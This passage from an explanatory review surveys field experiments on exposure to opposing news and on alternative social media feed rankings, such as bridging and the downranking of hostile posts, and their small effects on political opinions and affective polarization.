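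Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, made the smallest of these changes. In February and March 2018, he used Facebook ads to recruit 37,494 American adults for a survey. Near the end, a randomly chosen third were offered four liberal outlets to follow, such as MSNBC and *The New York Times*. Another third were offered four conservative ones, such as Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*, and the rest got no offer. Participants could follow an outlet with one click on Facebook's usual "Like Page" button. They were told that this could expose people to new perspectives, but nobody paid them to do it or reminded them afterwards.

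This setup is closer to how a real feature would work than Bail's Twitter experiment, because people could refuse the offer, unfollow an outlet later or scroll past its posts. But they followed whole outlets, whose posts appeared in the feed without a label marking them as a different view.

Of the people offered outlets from the other side, 48% followed at least one, compared with 59% of those offered outlets from their own side. About 1,800 participants also let a browser extension record their Facebook feeds and their visits to news sites. The table compares people who were offered outlets with people who weren't, over the first two weeks.

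| | Opposing outlets offered | Like-minded outlets offered |
|---|---|---|
| Extra posts from them in the feed | 31 | 64 |
| Usual visits to their websites | 1.70 | 13.21 |
| Extra visits | 1.34 (+79%) | 2.72 (+21%) |

People had been reading so little from these outlets that one or two extra visits in two weeks nearly doubled the total. They also shared more of the opposing outlets' posts. They shared some without comment, so they weren't just sharing them to mock them. Their reading of other news sites hardly changed. The effect on their reading shrank over time, but Levy could still detect it after twelve weeks.

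### Why fewer opposing posts got through

Offering people opposing outlets added only about half as many posts to their feeds as offering like-minded ones, partly because fewer people accepted the offer. To find the other reasons, Levy treated the number of posts someone sees as the number of outlets they follow, multiplied by each outlet's share of the feed and by the total number of posts they look at.

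Suppose people in one group follow two like-minded outlets, each of which supplies 1.5% of their feed, and look at 2,000 posts. They each see 2 × 0.015 × 2,000 = 60 posts from those outlets. People in a second group follow an average of 1.6 opposing outlets, each of which supplies 1% of their feed, and look at 1,900 posts. They see about 30 posts from those outlets, on average. They would see about 8 more if they followed two outlets, 15 more if each outlet supplied 1.5% of their feed, or fewer than 2 more if they looked at 2,000 posts. The other 5 or so posts in the 30-post gap arise because the three numbers are multiplied, so each increase makes the others larger.

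In Levy's data, too, the share of the feed mattered most. Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from an opposing outlet than from a like-minded one, even when they had followed both in the same survey. Weaker evidence suggested that people also used Facebook less after being offered opposing outlets. If so, a platform that wants to keep people on its site has a reason to show fewer posts from those outlets.

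The algorithm could do this without any information about politics, because it ranks posts partly by how people have responded to similar ones. The difference also grew slightly over time, as it would if people's own clicks were causing it.

This result seems to conflict with the evidence that people's choices of whom to follow divide their feeds more than ranking does. But Levy found that among people who got no offer, the news in the feed was no more like-minded than the outlets they followed. People who seek out an opposing outlet unprompted are probably more interested in it than people who follow one because a website suggested it, so the algorithm is less likely to demote its posts in their feeds. A counterpoint feature would mostly reach the less interested group, so it might need a fixed place on the page where the ranking can't push it down.

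### Warmer feelings, same opinions

About two months after the offer, 17,635 participants answered a second survey, which included 20 questions about issues and politicians in the news, such as new tariffs and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Offering people conservative outlets instead of liberal ones made a difference of only 0.005 standard deviations to their opinions, which could easily be chance. Levy also did not find that some people had moved towards the outlets while others had moved away.

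People's feelings about the two parties did change, though only slightly. Levy combined five measures of affective polarization, including the feeling thermometer and how upset people would be if a son or daughter married someone from the other party. People offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower than people offered like-minded ones. For people who followed an outlet because of the offer, the difference was 0.06 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties was 0.58 points smaller on average, and 0.96 points smaller for those who followed an outlet because of the offer.

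For comparison, the gap in a long-running American survey grew by between 3.83 and 10.52 points from 1996 to 2016, depending on which respondents researchers include. In an experiment by Hunt Allcott and others, leaving Facebook for a month in 2018 reduced the gap by 2.09 points. Both that estimate and Levy's thermometer result are uncertain, but the evidence for the combined measure is stronger.

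Levy found that the gap shrank mainly because people's feelings about the other party changed, rather than because they felt less warmly towards their own. The largest effect was on whether people found it difficult to see things from each party's point of view.

It isn't clear why feelings changed when opinions didn't. People didn't know much more about current events, and they didn't see the other party as less extreme. Levy suggests that they learned some of the reasons behind the other party's views. A supporter of rent control might discover that her opponents are worried about a shortage of new housing. She could then think better of them while still believing that protecting today's tenants matters more.

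Levy compared people offered opposing outlets with people offered like-minded ones, so some of the difference could come from like-minded outlets making people more hostile. His comparison with the control group suggests that the opposing outlets had the larger effect. But 49% of the control group answered the second survey, compared with 46% of those who got an offer, and after he accounted for this gap, he couldn't rule out that the opposing outlets had no effect.

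In the control group, about 17% of the news from partisan outlets was from the other side. Levy also estimated that raising this to 50% would shrink the thermometer gap by 3.94 points. This estimate relies on the small group with the browser extension and on the assumption that people wouldn't leave Facebook for another platform. If the feed became only as mixed as the news people read elsewhere online, the gap would shrink by an estimated 0.24 to 0.62 points.

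### Fewer posts from people's own side

A platform can also change the balance by showing people less from their own side. Nyhan and colleagues tried this around the 2020 US election, alongside their measurements of Facebook feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook demoted everything posted by like-minded friends, pages and groups in the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers. The rest kept their usual feeds, and participants didn't know which group they were in.

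| Share of posts seen | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Sources in the middle | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Posts from repeat sources of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

On a typical day, people with the usual feed saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. People with the changed feed saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Applying the percentages to these totals gives about 23 more posts from sources with no clear political side and about 16 more from opposing sources, in place of some of the 51 lost like-minded posts.

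People partly counteracted the change. They were more likely than the control group to respond to each like-minded post they saw and less likely to respond to each opposing one. They still clicked on, liked, shared and commented on opposing posts more often in total, because they saw more of them. They spent about as much time on Facebook as the control group and didn't report getting more like-minded news elsewhere.

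After the election, the researchers compared the two groups on eight measures that they had chosen in advance:

- affective polarization
- how extreme people's ideology was
- how closely their positions on issues matched their ideology
- how closely their opinions of social and political groups matched it
- how closely their votes and ratings of candidates matched it
- whether they believed their own side's claims about election misconduct and the result
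- their views of the electoral system
- their respect for election norms

None of these changed measurably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, for votes and ratings of candidates, was 0.056 SD toward greater loyalty to people's own side, but it was less precise and not statistically significant. Nyhan and colleagues also made 272 estimates for particular groups, such as people with extreme views or those who had seen the most like-minded content. None was significant after they corrected for the number of estimates.

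The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization as small as about 0.02 SD among its participants, so it would probably have detected one as large as Levy's 0.03. Estimates weighted to represent Facebook users in general are less certain and rule out only effects larger than about 0.1 SD.

This is strong evidence that three months with fewer like-minded posts did little to reduce polarization during an election. It is weaker evidence about the earlier years in which people formed their opinions. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not increase like-minded content, which they note might do more harm than reducing it does good.

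### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Facebook is a small part of most people's news. Switching channels is a much bigger change for someone who watches two hours of partisan television a day. In 2020 the American political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News and paid some of them to watch its more liberal rival, CNN.

The researchers told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN. They invited these households by letter to take a paid survey, then kept only people willing to watch CNN for money. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that this left 763 people, nearly all white and most strongly conservative. They watched an average of 14 hours of Fox's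 evening programmes a week.

A randomly chosen 40% of participants got $15 an hour to watch CNN on weekday evenings from 31 August to 25 September. They watched an average of 5.8 hours a week, or about 23 hours in total. To get the money, they had to answer surprise questions about the programmes, and on average they got 12.4 out of 15 right.

Three days after the payments ended, the CNN viewers differed from the control group on many subjects the channels had covered. They were more worried about COVID-19 and more supportive of voting by post. They were less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, or that more police would be shot by Black Lives Matter activists if Joe Biden won. They also rated Donald Trump 3 points lower on a feeling thermometer.

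They remained conservative, however. Their attitudes to policing, climate change and race stayed largely the same, and Picot's interview reports no effect on how they voted for president. Their trust in Trump and opinion of Fox fell, but their trust in Biden and opinion of CNN didn't rise. They also agreed less, by 0.20 SD, that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad.

Two months later, most of the viewers had stopped watching CNN and gone back to Fox. Lempinen reports that their earlier opinions had returned too. This suggests that people can learn from an opposing source without coming to like it, and that what they learn in a month soon fades when they return to watching their usual channel for 14 hours a week.

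The experiment can't separate the effect of watching CNN from the effect of watching less Fox, since the payments changed both. Broockman and Kalla could afford to test only one direction. They chose to pay Fox viewers to watch CNN because they wanted to know whether a channel friendly to the president in office was hiding his failings. They said they would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox if the president had been a Democrat.

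### The stories each side leaves out

The two researchers call their explanation partisan coverage filtering, which means that an outlet chooses which facts to report according to whether they help its side. In a passage quoted in Mediaite's *What Happens To Fox News Viewers When They Are Paid to Watch*, they distinguish it from the better-known concepts of agenda setting, which makes a subject seem important by covering it often, and framing, which presents a subject from a particular angle. Filtering can keep people from hearing about an event at all.

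In September 2020, Fox covered Trump's failures in handling the pandemic much less than CNN did, while CNN gave much less coverage than Fox to his success in getting the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to establish normal relations with Israel.

An outlet can mislead people with true stories by choosing which ones to report. Suppose a mayor has ten successes and ten failures. A friendly newspaper reports all the successes and two of the failures, and a hostile one does the opposite. Someone who reads only the friendly paper sees twelve stories, ten of them good, and sensibly concludes that the mayor is doing well. If she then reads the hostile paper too, she learns of eight more failures and can lower her opinion of the mayor without adopting that paper's politics.

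This may explain why the Fox viewers didn't simply reject what they heard. People can answer an argument about gun control with replies they have used before, but they have no reply ready for a fact that is new to them. PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* summarises the final article, published in 2025, and gives a similar explanation: people who keep encountering new information can overcome their tendency to reason towards the conclusion they prefer.

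Filtering is a difficulty for counterpoint features that attach a reply to the article someone is reading. If a reader's usual outlets never mention a story, she has no article on it where a website could attach the other side's version. The feature would need to look for stories those outlets left out as well as opposing arguments.

### A newsletter of underreported news

The Blindspot Report, a weekly newsletter from the news company Ground News, features stories that outlets on one political side have mostly ignored and shows how coverage divides between left and right. *Beyond partisan filters* (Bram, 2024) reports a July 2021 test of whether reading these stories changes people's minds.

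Bram chose two stories that left-leaning outlets had neglected, about the Biden administration's decision to send back refugees fleeing Cuba by sea and its assessment that COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory. Bram also chose two that right-leaning outlets had neglected, about a Republican governor's statement that vaccine misinformation was deadly and a leak of alleged Kremlin papers about a plot to put Trump in the White House. Bram randomly varied which stories appeared in subscribers' newsletters, and surveyed people the day before the newsletter went out and again starting the day after. A total of 1,234 people answered both surveys.

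Three of the stories had no clear effect. After the story about Cuban refugees, Democrats thought the two parties were closer together on the issue, and Republicans became more supportive of letting the refugees in.

Bram thinks this story worked because it was surprising. Biden had promised to admit more refugees, so few people in either party would have expected his administration to turn them away. Readers may already have heard about the other three subjects and made up their minds.

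Right-leaning outlets were the ones covering the Cuban story, so the Republican result isn't evidence for showing people the other side's news. It is also unclear whether Republicans were reacting to the refugees' situation or to Biden, since the story was about a Democratic president turning refugees away. Democrats did see news that their own side had neglected, but it changed their view of the parties and not their own position.

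Chance may also have played a part. Bram measured four attitudes on each of four stories, and among all participants, none of the 16 comparisons passed the stricter test needed for so many. Only 222 participants were Republicans, and not all of them received the Cuban story. All participants had signed up for a newsletter about media bias, so they were probably more open to such stories than most people.

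### Seven months in Türkiye

All these experiments were mainly or entirely about American politics, and the longest lasted three months. In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) studied 4,720 people in Türkiye between 2021 and 2022. They assigned supporters of President Erdoğan's ruling party, the AKP, to outlets critical of the government, and the party's opponents to pro-government outlets. A control group got no outlet. For seven months, the other participants followed their outlet on social media, received its top headlines once a week through a phone app, and could earn rewards in monthly quizzes about its stories.

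AKP supporters and opponents both moved towards the other side when an opposing outlet was added to their news. Supporters with a critical outlet became 6 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for the party, and opponents with a pro-government outlet became 5 points more likely to say so. On a five-point scale, supporters' liking for the AKP fell by 0.14 points and opponents' rose by 0.19.

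These changes took time. At four months, the opponents who got pro-government news felt slightly worse about the AKP, which looks like backlash, but by seven months this had reversed. Affective polarization had fallen at four months, but this drop had disappeared by seven months. More than a year after the experiment, only the effects of pro-government outlets on people's attitudes to the parties remained.

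Bowles and colleagues consider this a mixed result. Pro-government outlets made people more satisfied with how democracy works in Türkiye, but also reduced support for democratic principles by 0.15 standard deviations among people with weaker party loyalties. Where a government controls much of the press, efforts to bring people closer to the other side can move them toward the government's view of itself.

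### Why the effects differ

The table puts the five experiments side by side. Negative numbers for feelings mean less polarization, except for the rating of Trump.

| Experiment | Change in people's news | Feelings | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, US, 2018 | Offer of opposing instead of like-minded outlets, two months | −0.03 SD; thermometer gap −0.58 points | No detectable effect (0.005 SD) |
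| Nyhan and colleagues, US, 2020 | A third less like-minded content, three months | No measurable effect (within 0.03 SD of zero) | No measurable effect |
| Broockman and Kalla, US, 2020 | 5.8 hours of CNN a week, four weeks | Trump −3 points; no fall in affective polarization | Moved on subjects CNN covered, then faded |
| Bram, mostly US, 2021 | One newsletter | Feelings towards the parties not measured | Republicans moved on one story of four |
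| Bowles and colleagues, Türkiye, 2021–22 | An opposing outlet, seven months | Fall at four months, gone by seven | Vote intentions moved 5–6 percentage points |

The two Facebook results are closer than they look, since one effect is very small and the other is too small to measure. Still, it seems odd that the bigger change to the feed had less effect. Levy's offer added about two opposing posts a day, averaged over everyone who received it, whether or not they accepted, while Nyhan's participants got about 16 more a day.

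But the extra posts in Levy's study came from news outlets, and much of what people read from them was about politics. In Nyhan's study, they came from friends, pages and groups of every kind. If about 7% of them were political, as in a typical user's feed, only about one of the 16 extra posts was about politics, so Levy's participants may have received more added political content. They had also agreed to follow the outlets after reading that this might show them new perspectives, whereas Nyhan's participants saw their feeds change without choosing any new sources.

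The experiments also changed people's news in different ways. Nyhan's participants lost many like-minded posts, but much of what they got instead had no clear political side. Broockman and Kalla's participants swapped hours of Fox for hours of CNN, so they lost one side's account of events and gained the other's. Levy added opposing outlets for some people and like-minded outlets for others, then compared the two groups. That contrast is larger than the one between a feed with a few opposing posts and an unchanged feed.

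But a small dose can't fully explain the weak results. Bowles and colleagues cite an American experiment that Andrew Guess and others published in 2021. Participants followed an opposing outlet on Facebook and also got an incentive to make an opposing outlet their browser's home page. Neither their feelings nor their opinions changed. Levy's effect is so small that it could easily fail to show up in a different sample or year.

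The results also depend on what researchers measure. In Levy's experiment, people's feelings changed but their opinions didn't. The Fox viewers changed their opinions, but Bowles and colleagues report that their affective polarization didn't fall. The amount of detail people saw may explain the difference. A few headlines a day might be enough to suggest that the other side has its reasons, but teaching people facts that their usual channel had left out took hours of television. Those facts made Trump look worse without giving viewers any reason to like Democrats more.

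The unfinished review of 63 articles mentioned earlier found a similar difference. In *Reviewing the Evidence on Cross-Cutting Exposure and (De)polarisation*, a report of Biying Wu-Ouyang's conference talk, Bruns (2024) writes that studies of how people felt about candidates mostly found that exposure to opposing views reduced polarization, while studies of parties or issues mostly found no effect. It made no difference whether the exposure was online or offline. About 70% of the articles were about the United States. A review that counts studies gives a small survey as much weight as an experiment with thousands of people, so it can't measure how large a typical effect is.

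The timing of the last survey can also change the answer. Broockman and Kalla would have reported a lasting change if they had stopped surveying people three days after the payments ended. The study in Türkiye found less hostility and a slight backlash against the ruling party after four months, but both were gone three months later. Levy's final survey came after two months, so nobody knows whether his participants' warmer feelings would have lasted, even if the opposing outlets had stayed in their feeds.

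## Does it matter which opposing posts are shown?

Most of the experiments described so far chose extra content by its source. Someone who follows an outlet from the other side sees its jibes as well as its interviews and investigations. If the jibes make her more hostile and the interviews make her less so, the average effect could be close to zero even though both kinds of post affect her. Some researchers therefore choose posts for other qualities, such as whether they are civil, informative, or liked by both sides. A feed built this way may contain many opposing posts or hardly any.

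### Ranking by what both sides like

Suppose a platform has 700 left-leaning users and 300 right-leaning ones. Post A mocks a Republican senator, and 90% of the left and 10% of the right like it. Post B explains why local hospitals are short of nurses, and 55% of each side like it. If the platform ranks posts by likes, A comes first with 660 (630 + 30), ahead of B with 550 (385 + 165). A personalised feed would also put A first for left-leaning users, because far more of them like A than like B.

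Bridging-based ranking can instead score each post by the lower of its two approval rates. Post A then scores 10 and post B scores 55, so everyone sees B first.

Ranking posts by the lower of the two sides' approval rates gives a post that only 4% of each side like a score of 4. If a platform instead ranked posts by how evenly the two sides approve of them, B would still beat A, but it would tie with that unpopular post.

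Posts that argue for one side tend to score lower than B. A conservative's thoughtful case for school vouchers might appeal to 70% of the right and 30% of the left. It would score 30, which ranks it below the post about nurses but above a sneering post about vouchers that only 10% of the left like. Bridging therefore ranks the more persuasive or polite of two opposing posts higher, but ranks both below posts that nobody disputes.

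New posts have no likes yet, and outside researchers usually can't see who liked what. They can instead use a language model to predict what each side would like, or score the text for qualities such as compassion and reasoning. Researchers at CNetS, a research centre at Indiana University, proposed looking at the range of political views among people who respond to a post and the emotions in their responses. They need both measures because a vicious argument can also attract people from every side.

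### Unexpected messengers

Another approach keeps the disagreement but changes who expresses it. A "surprising validator" is a credible source who endorses an idea that people associate with the other side. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2013 paper by Edward Glaeser and Cass Sunstein and gives examples of surprising posts, including a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration and a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.

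Such a source can persuade people because it has no obvious ulterior motive for what it says. The voter in the earlier example was 60% sure that a housing law would help tenants, and an attack by a landlords' newspaper made her more confident. An attack by a tenants' union should make her less confident. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the union would attack a law that would help tenants, and a 30% chance that it would attack one that wouldn't. After the attack, her confidence should fall to (0.6 × 0.05) ÷ (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 20%.

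Surprising posts might also improve feelings between the parties. Stray and colleagues cite research showing that people think their opponents are more extreme and more alike than they are. People also expect their own side to disapprove if they engage with the other. A conservative who sees liberals disagreeing with each other about immigration, or a fellow conservative praising a Democrat, has some reason to doubt these beliefs.

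### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested both ideas in people's real feeds. Its organisers invited researchers to design new ways of ranking social media posts. Judges chose eight finalists from 21 entries, and three of the finalists' designs went into the experiment. The organisers added two of their own, which used software from Jigsaw, a part of Google that also helped fund the work.

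The experiment included 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the presidential election and Donald Trump's inauguration. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first posts in their feed, usually about 50, to the researchers' server. The server could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared. Posts for the 2,729 people in the control group went through the same server, with the same delay, but came back unchanged.

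Each of the other participants got one of five rankers:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity, respect and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, but also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both the average Democrat and the average Republican to find valuable, interesting and engaging. It favoured posts by the lower of the two scores, as in the example of the nurses.
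- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradicted people's ideas about Democrats and Republicans. It also used posts that the participant would probably disagree with from sources she usually agreed with, and the reverse.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable news outlets, on subjects similar to those already in the person's feed. The stories made up no more than 15% of the posts.

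The researchers measured affective polarization by combining feeling thermometers for each party's voters with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 SD compared with the control group. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of the two parties' voters, which averaged about 40 degrees, fell by 1.5 degrees. The evidence for this thermometer result is slightly weaker than the evidence for the combined measure.

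The table gives the effect of each ranker. The experience score combines answers to questions about whether people made meaningful connections, learned something useful, or saw things that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. A dagger marks results that would appear less than 5% of the time if the ranker had no effect.

| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
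|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

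People seemed to become a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own, though neither change was clear by itself. Their trust in people in general also rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rankers didn't measurably change well-being, empathy for the other party, or support for political violence. Even *Add News*, which was designed to inform people, didn't improve their knowledge of the news.

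*Diverse Approval* is the purest example of bridging by approval, and it had the smallest effect on polarization. The most effective rankers either added ordinary news or moved hostile posts down. This is some evidence against the idea that posts with cross-party appeal bring people together, but it doesn't refute it. The researchers hadn't systematically checked whether the language model's predictions of what each party would like matched what real Democrats and Republicans liked. Stray and colleagues also acknowledge that the differences between the rankers could be due to chance.

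### The ranker that tried to surprise people

*Challenging Stereotypes* came closest to showing people something they didn't expect to hear. It had no clear effect on polarization, and people reported worse experiences with it. It also failed to correct one of the misperceptions it targeted. People who had it gave slightly higher estimates of the other party's support for violence than the control group did, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

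The researchers suggest that people may dislike seeing their assumptions contradicted, or may miss posts from accounts they chose to follow. Missing those posts doesn't fully explain it, because *Diverse Approval* also replaced people's political posts with ones from other sources, and their reported experience hardly changed. But people spent half a minute less per day on X with *Diverse Approval*, so they may have enjoyed it less than their answers suggest.

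This is only a partial test of surprising validators. A language model chose the posts, and many of them were probably much weaker than a respected conservative's defence of a liberal policy. One of the designers' examples of surprising content, that Texas produces more solar energy than California, doesn't involve a messenger. The software that rated new posts also broke down around 12 January, so people who took the final survey after that had been seeing older posts.

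### How firm are the results?

The drop in polarization is small enough that details of the analysis matter. The team planned to correct its main results for the number of outcomes it measured, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, but the paper's tables of results don't mention this correction. With ten main outcomes, the simplest correction would accept only results with less than a 0.5% chance of appearing if the rankers did nothing. That chance is about 2% for the drop in polarization, so it would fail this test, though the worse user experience would pass.

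Combining the rankers gives the experiment more statistical power, and the researchers had planned to do this before they saw the data. But the combined result shows only whether rankers designed by well-informed researchers reduce polarization on average, so a platform can't use it to choose a ranker.

The researchers also lost many participants. More than 250,000 people began the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Only 3,739 answered the final survey, and 53% answered at least one of the two surveys after the changes began. People who dropped out in the first week can't have been reacting to a changed feed, because everyone kept their usual feed for at least two weeks. After that, people with a changed feed were about as likely to answer the surveys as the control group. The comparison between the groups therefore looks fair, but those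 who stayed may not resemble social media users in general. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

The extension also had no effect on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. On a computer, participants averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X, where the extra 0.32 minutes equals about 19 seconds.

Those seconds matter to the argument that platforms could reduce polarization without losing business, but the combined time figures may not cover all five rankers. They are almost identical to the published figures for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone. A simple average of the five results for X gives an increase of only 0.13 minutes, or 8 seconds. Either way, the changes are small, and the results for *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* show that a ranker can reduce polarization while people spend more time on X.

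### Fewer attacks, without more opponents

One of the two most effective rankers moved hostile posts down, and an earlier experiment on X had tested that change alone. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 campaign. They thought earlier experiments had produced mixed results because adding posts from the other side is an imprecise way to change what people see, so they targeted the posts most likely to make people hostile.

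A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. Before the researchers changed anything, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which 10.6%, or about 17, were hostile.

The experiment lasted ten days, and feeds stayed the same for the first three. For the next seven, the researchers moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds, and that group saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. In a separate test, another group got extra hostile posts and saw 23% more than its own control group. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, stressed to Northeastern University that the team, worried about censorship, hadn't removed any posts. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any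 effect on their experience.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer the next day, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Moving hostile posts down also made people feel less angry and sad while scrolling, and adding them made people feel angrier and sadder, but these effects didn't last until the survey after the experiment. Neither change had a clear effect on how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts.

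The extra hostile posts agreed with each participant's politics. Democrats, for example, saw more posts attacking Republicans and felt colder towards Republicans as a result. So posts from a person's own side can make her more hostile even if she sees nothing from the other side. Adding opposing arguments also seems unnecessary for making people warmer, since moving hostile posts down did so on its own.

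Showing Facebook users fewer like-minded posts in 2020 may have had no measurable effect partly because their feeds stayed almost as uncivil. Nyhan's team cut the like-minded share of people's feeds by about a third, but the uncivil share fell by only about a tenth. Piccardi and colleagues left most like-minded posts alone and moved nearly all the hostile ones. The two teams defined hostility differently, and Piccardi's participants all had plenty of politics in their feeds, so the comparison is only suggestive.

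### A small effect on everyone or a large one on a few

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that its small effect still matters. American affective polarization has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the last four decades, so a drop of 1.5 degrees would reverse about two and a half years of growth.

The team also expects a larger effect if a platform changes its own ranking, partly because the platform could change feeds on phones. People who become less hostile may also share fewer hostile posts, which would improve their friends' feeds. Politicians and journalists might change what they write if civil posts reach more people. These predictions are reasonable, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test the last two. Writers might also learn which phrases the software ranks highly without becoming any fairer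 to their opponents.

Stray and colleagues note that their result resembles those of earlier experiments, citing drops of 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's and 0.96 in Levy's. The three numbers measure slightly different things. Piccardi's is the change in warmth towards the other party, while the other two are changes in the gap in warmth between the parties. Levy's also covers only people who followed an outlet because of his offer, not everyone who received the offer. But all three experiments found small effects in the same direction.

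Short exercises such as watching a video, taking a quiz or talking to an opponent do better at first, but their effect wears off. A 2025 meta-analysis by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, which Stray and colleagues cite, found that attempts to reduce polarization, mostly of this kind, shifted feelings by an average of 5.4 degrees, compared with 1.5 for the new rankers. If the 5.4-degree effect halved every two weeks, it would be 1.35 degrees after four weeks, less than the rankers' effect.

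The overall effect also depends on how many people an intervention reaches. If 2% of a platform's users take a quiz that improves their feelings by 5.4 degrees, the average improvement across all users is about 0.1 degrees. A new ranking affects everyone who opens the feed, and the platform can leave it on.

But nobody has shown that the rankers' effect would last after the platform turned them off, or that it would keep growing if they stayed on. In its post, the team calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". People took the final survey while they still had the extension, about three or four months after most of the rankers had started. That is long enough to suggest that the effect doesn't depend on novelty, but not to support the claim that it compounds. Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, a system that would let users of Bluesky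 and similar apps choose feeds of this kind, so longer tests may become possible.

### Five ways to choose three posts

Real feeds change in many ways at once, so Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen built a much simpler one for *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024). They ran their experiment in the US in 2023, and a version of the paper appeared at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2026.

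First, about 500 liberals and conservatives voted up or down on 72 short posts about six topics, or passed if they were unsure or indifferent. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion had been good for humanity, and three were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Another 1,000 people then gave their views on each topic, read three posts about it, and gave their views again.

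The researchers chose these posts in one of five ways. Some people got random posts, while others got the posts with the most votes of any kind (engagement ranking) or the most upvotes from their own side (personalised engagement ranking). The bridging feed contained the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes. The "intelligence-based" feed showed people the posts with the highest total of upvotes from the other side and passes from their own.

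That last feed is close to a set of counterpoints. It selects posts that the other side likes and the reader's own side neither likes nor rejects. Downvotes from liberals don't help a post, so the method tends to leave out the opposing posts that would annoy liberals most.

For each feed, Burton and colleagues drew 10,000 groups of 100 people from those who had seen it. They measured how much closer together each group's opinions had moved and how much more accurate its average prediction had become. The table shows how often a group with one feed did better than a group with another, where 50% would mean no difference.

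| Compared with | Bridging feed brought opinions closer | Intelligence-based feed improved predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% |
| Random posts | 35% | 67% |
| The other new feed | 33% | 57% |

Bridging brought people together more than a feed of their own side's favourites did, but less than three random posts did. The intelligence-based feed, which showed opposing posts that people could tolerate, produced more consensus than bridging about two times in three. Bridging may have done worse partly because its posts were chosen for an even balance of votes, which can favour a post that few people on either side liked.

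The feed of posts with the most votes of any kind led to the most accurate predictions, even though people found its posts less civil and more emotional than those in any other feed. This also complicates the case for showing civil posts, but the result may be luck. There were only three predictions, and the most popular posts may have happened to argue for what later occurred.

Personalised engagement ranking did worst on both consensus and accuracy, but people found its posts the most insightful and upvoted them the most. A platform that asked users which feed they preferred would probably have chosen this ranking.

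The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* quotes Burton as saying that the results suggest it is possible to design feeds that "don't divide or mislead people". That's more hopeful than the results justify. The effects varied greatly by topic, as the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) notes, and there were only about 200 people for each kind of feed. Drawing 10,000 groups from the same 200 people doesn't add information about anyone else, so the percentages don't show how likely the results are to hold up in a new sample. The experiment also measured opinions right after people had read three posts, and didn't ask how they felt about the other side.

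### Adding randomness

Choosing posts carefully has such mixed results that a platform could simply add some at random. Proma, Baten and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks*, tested this online with 163 people. Over five rounds, participants rated statements about climate change spending from 1 to 7 and explained their answers. They then read three other people's answers, could change their own, and chose three people to follow.

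In one version, the site suggested people with similar views, and participants saw the answers of those they followed. In the other, the site suggested people at random, and participants saw answers from only one of the three people they had chosen, plus two strangers.

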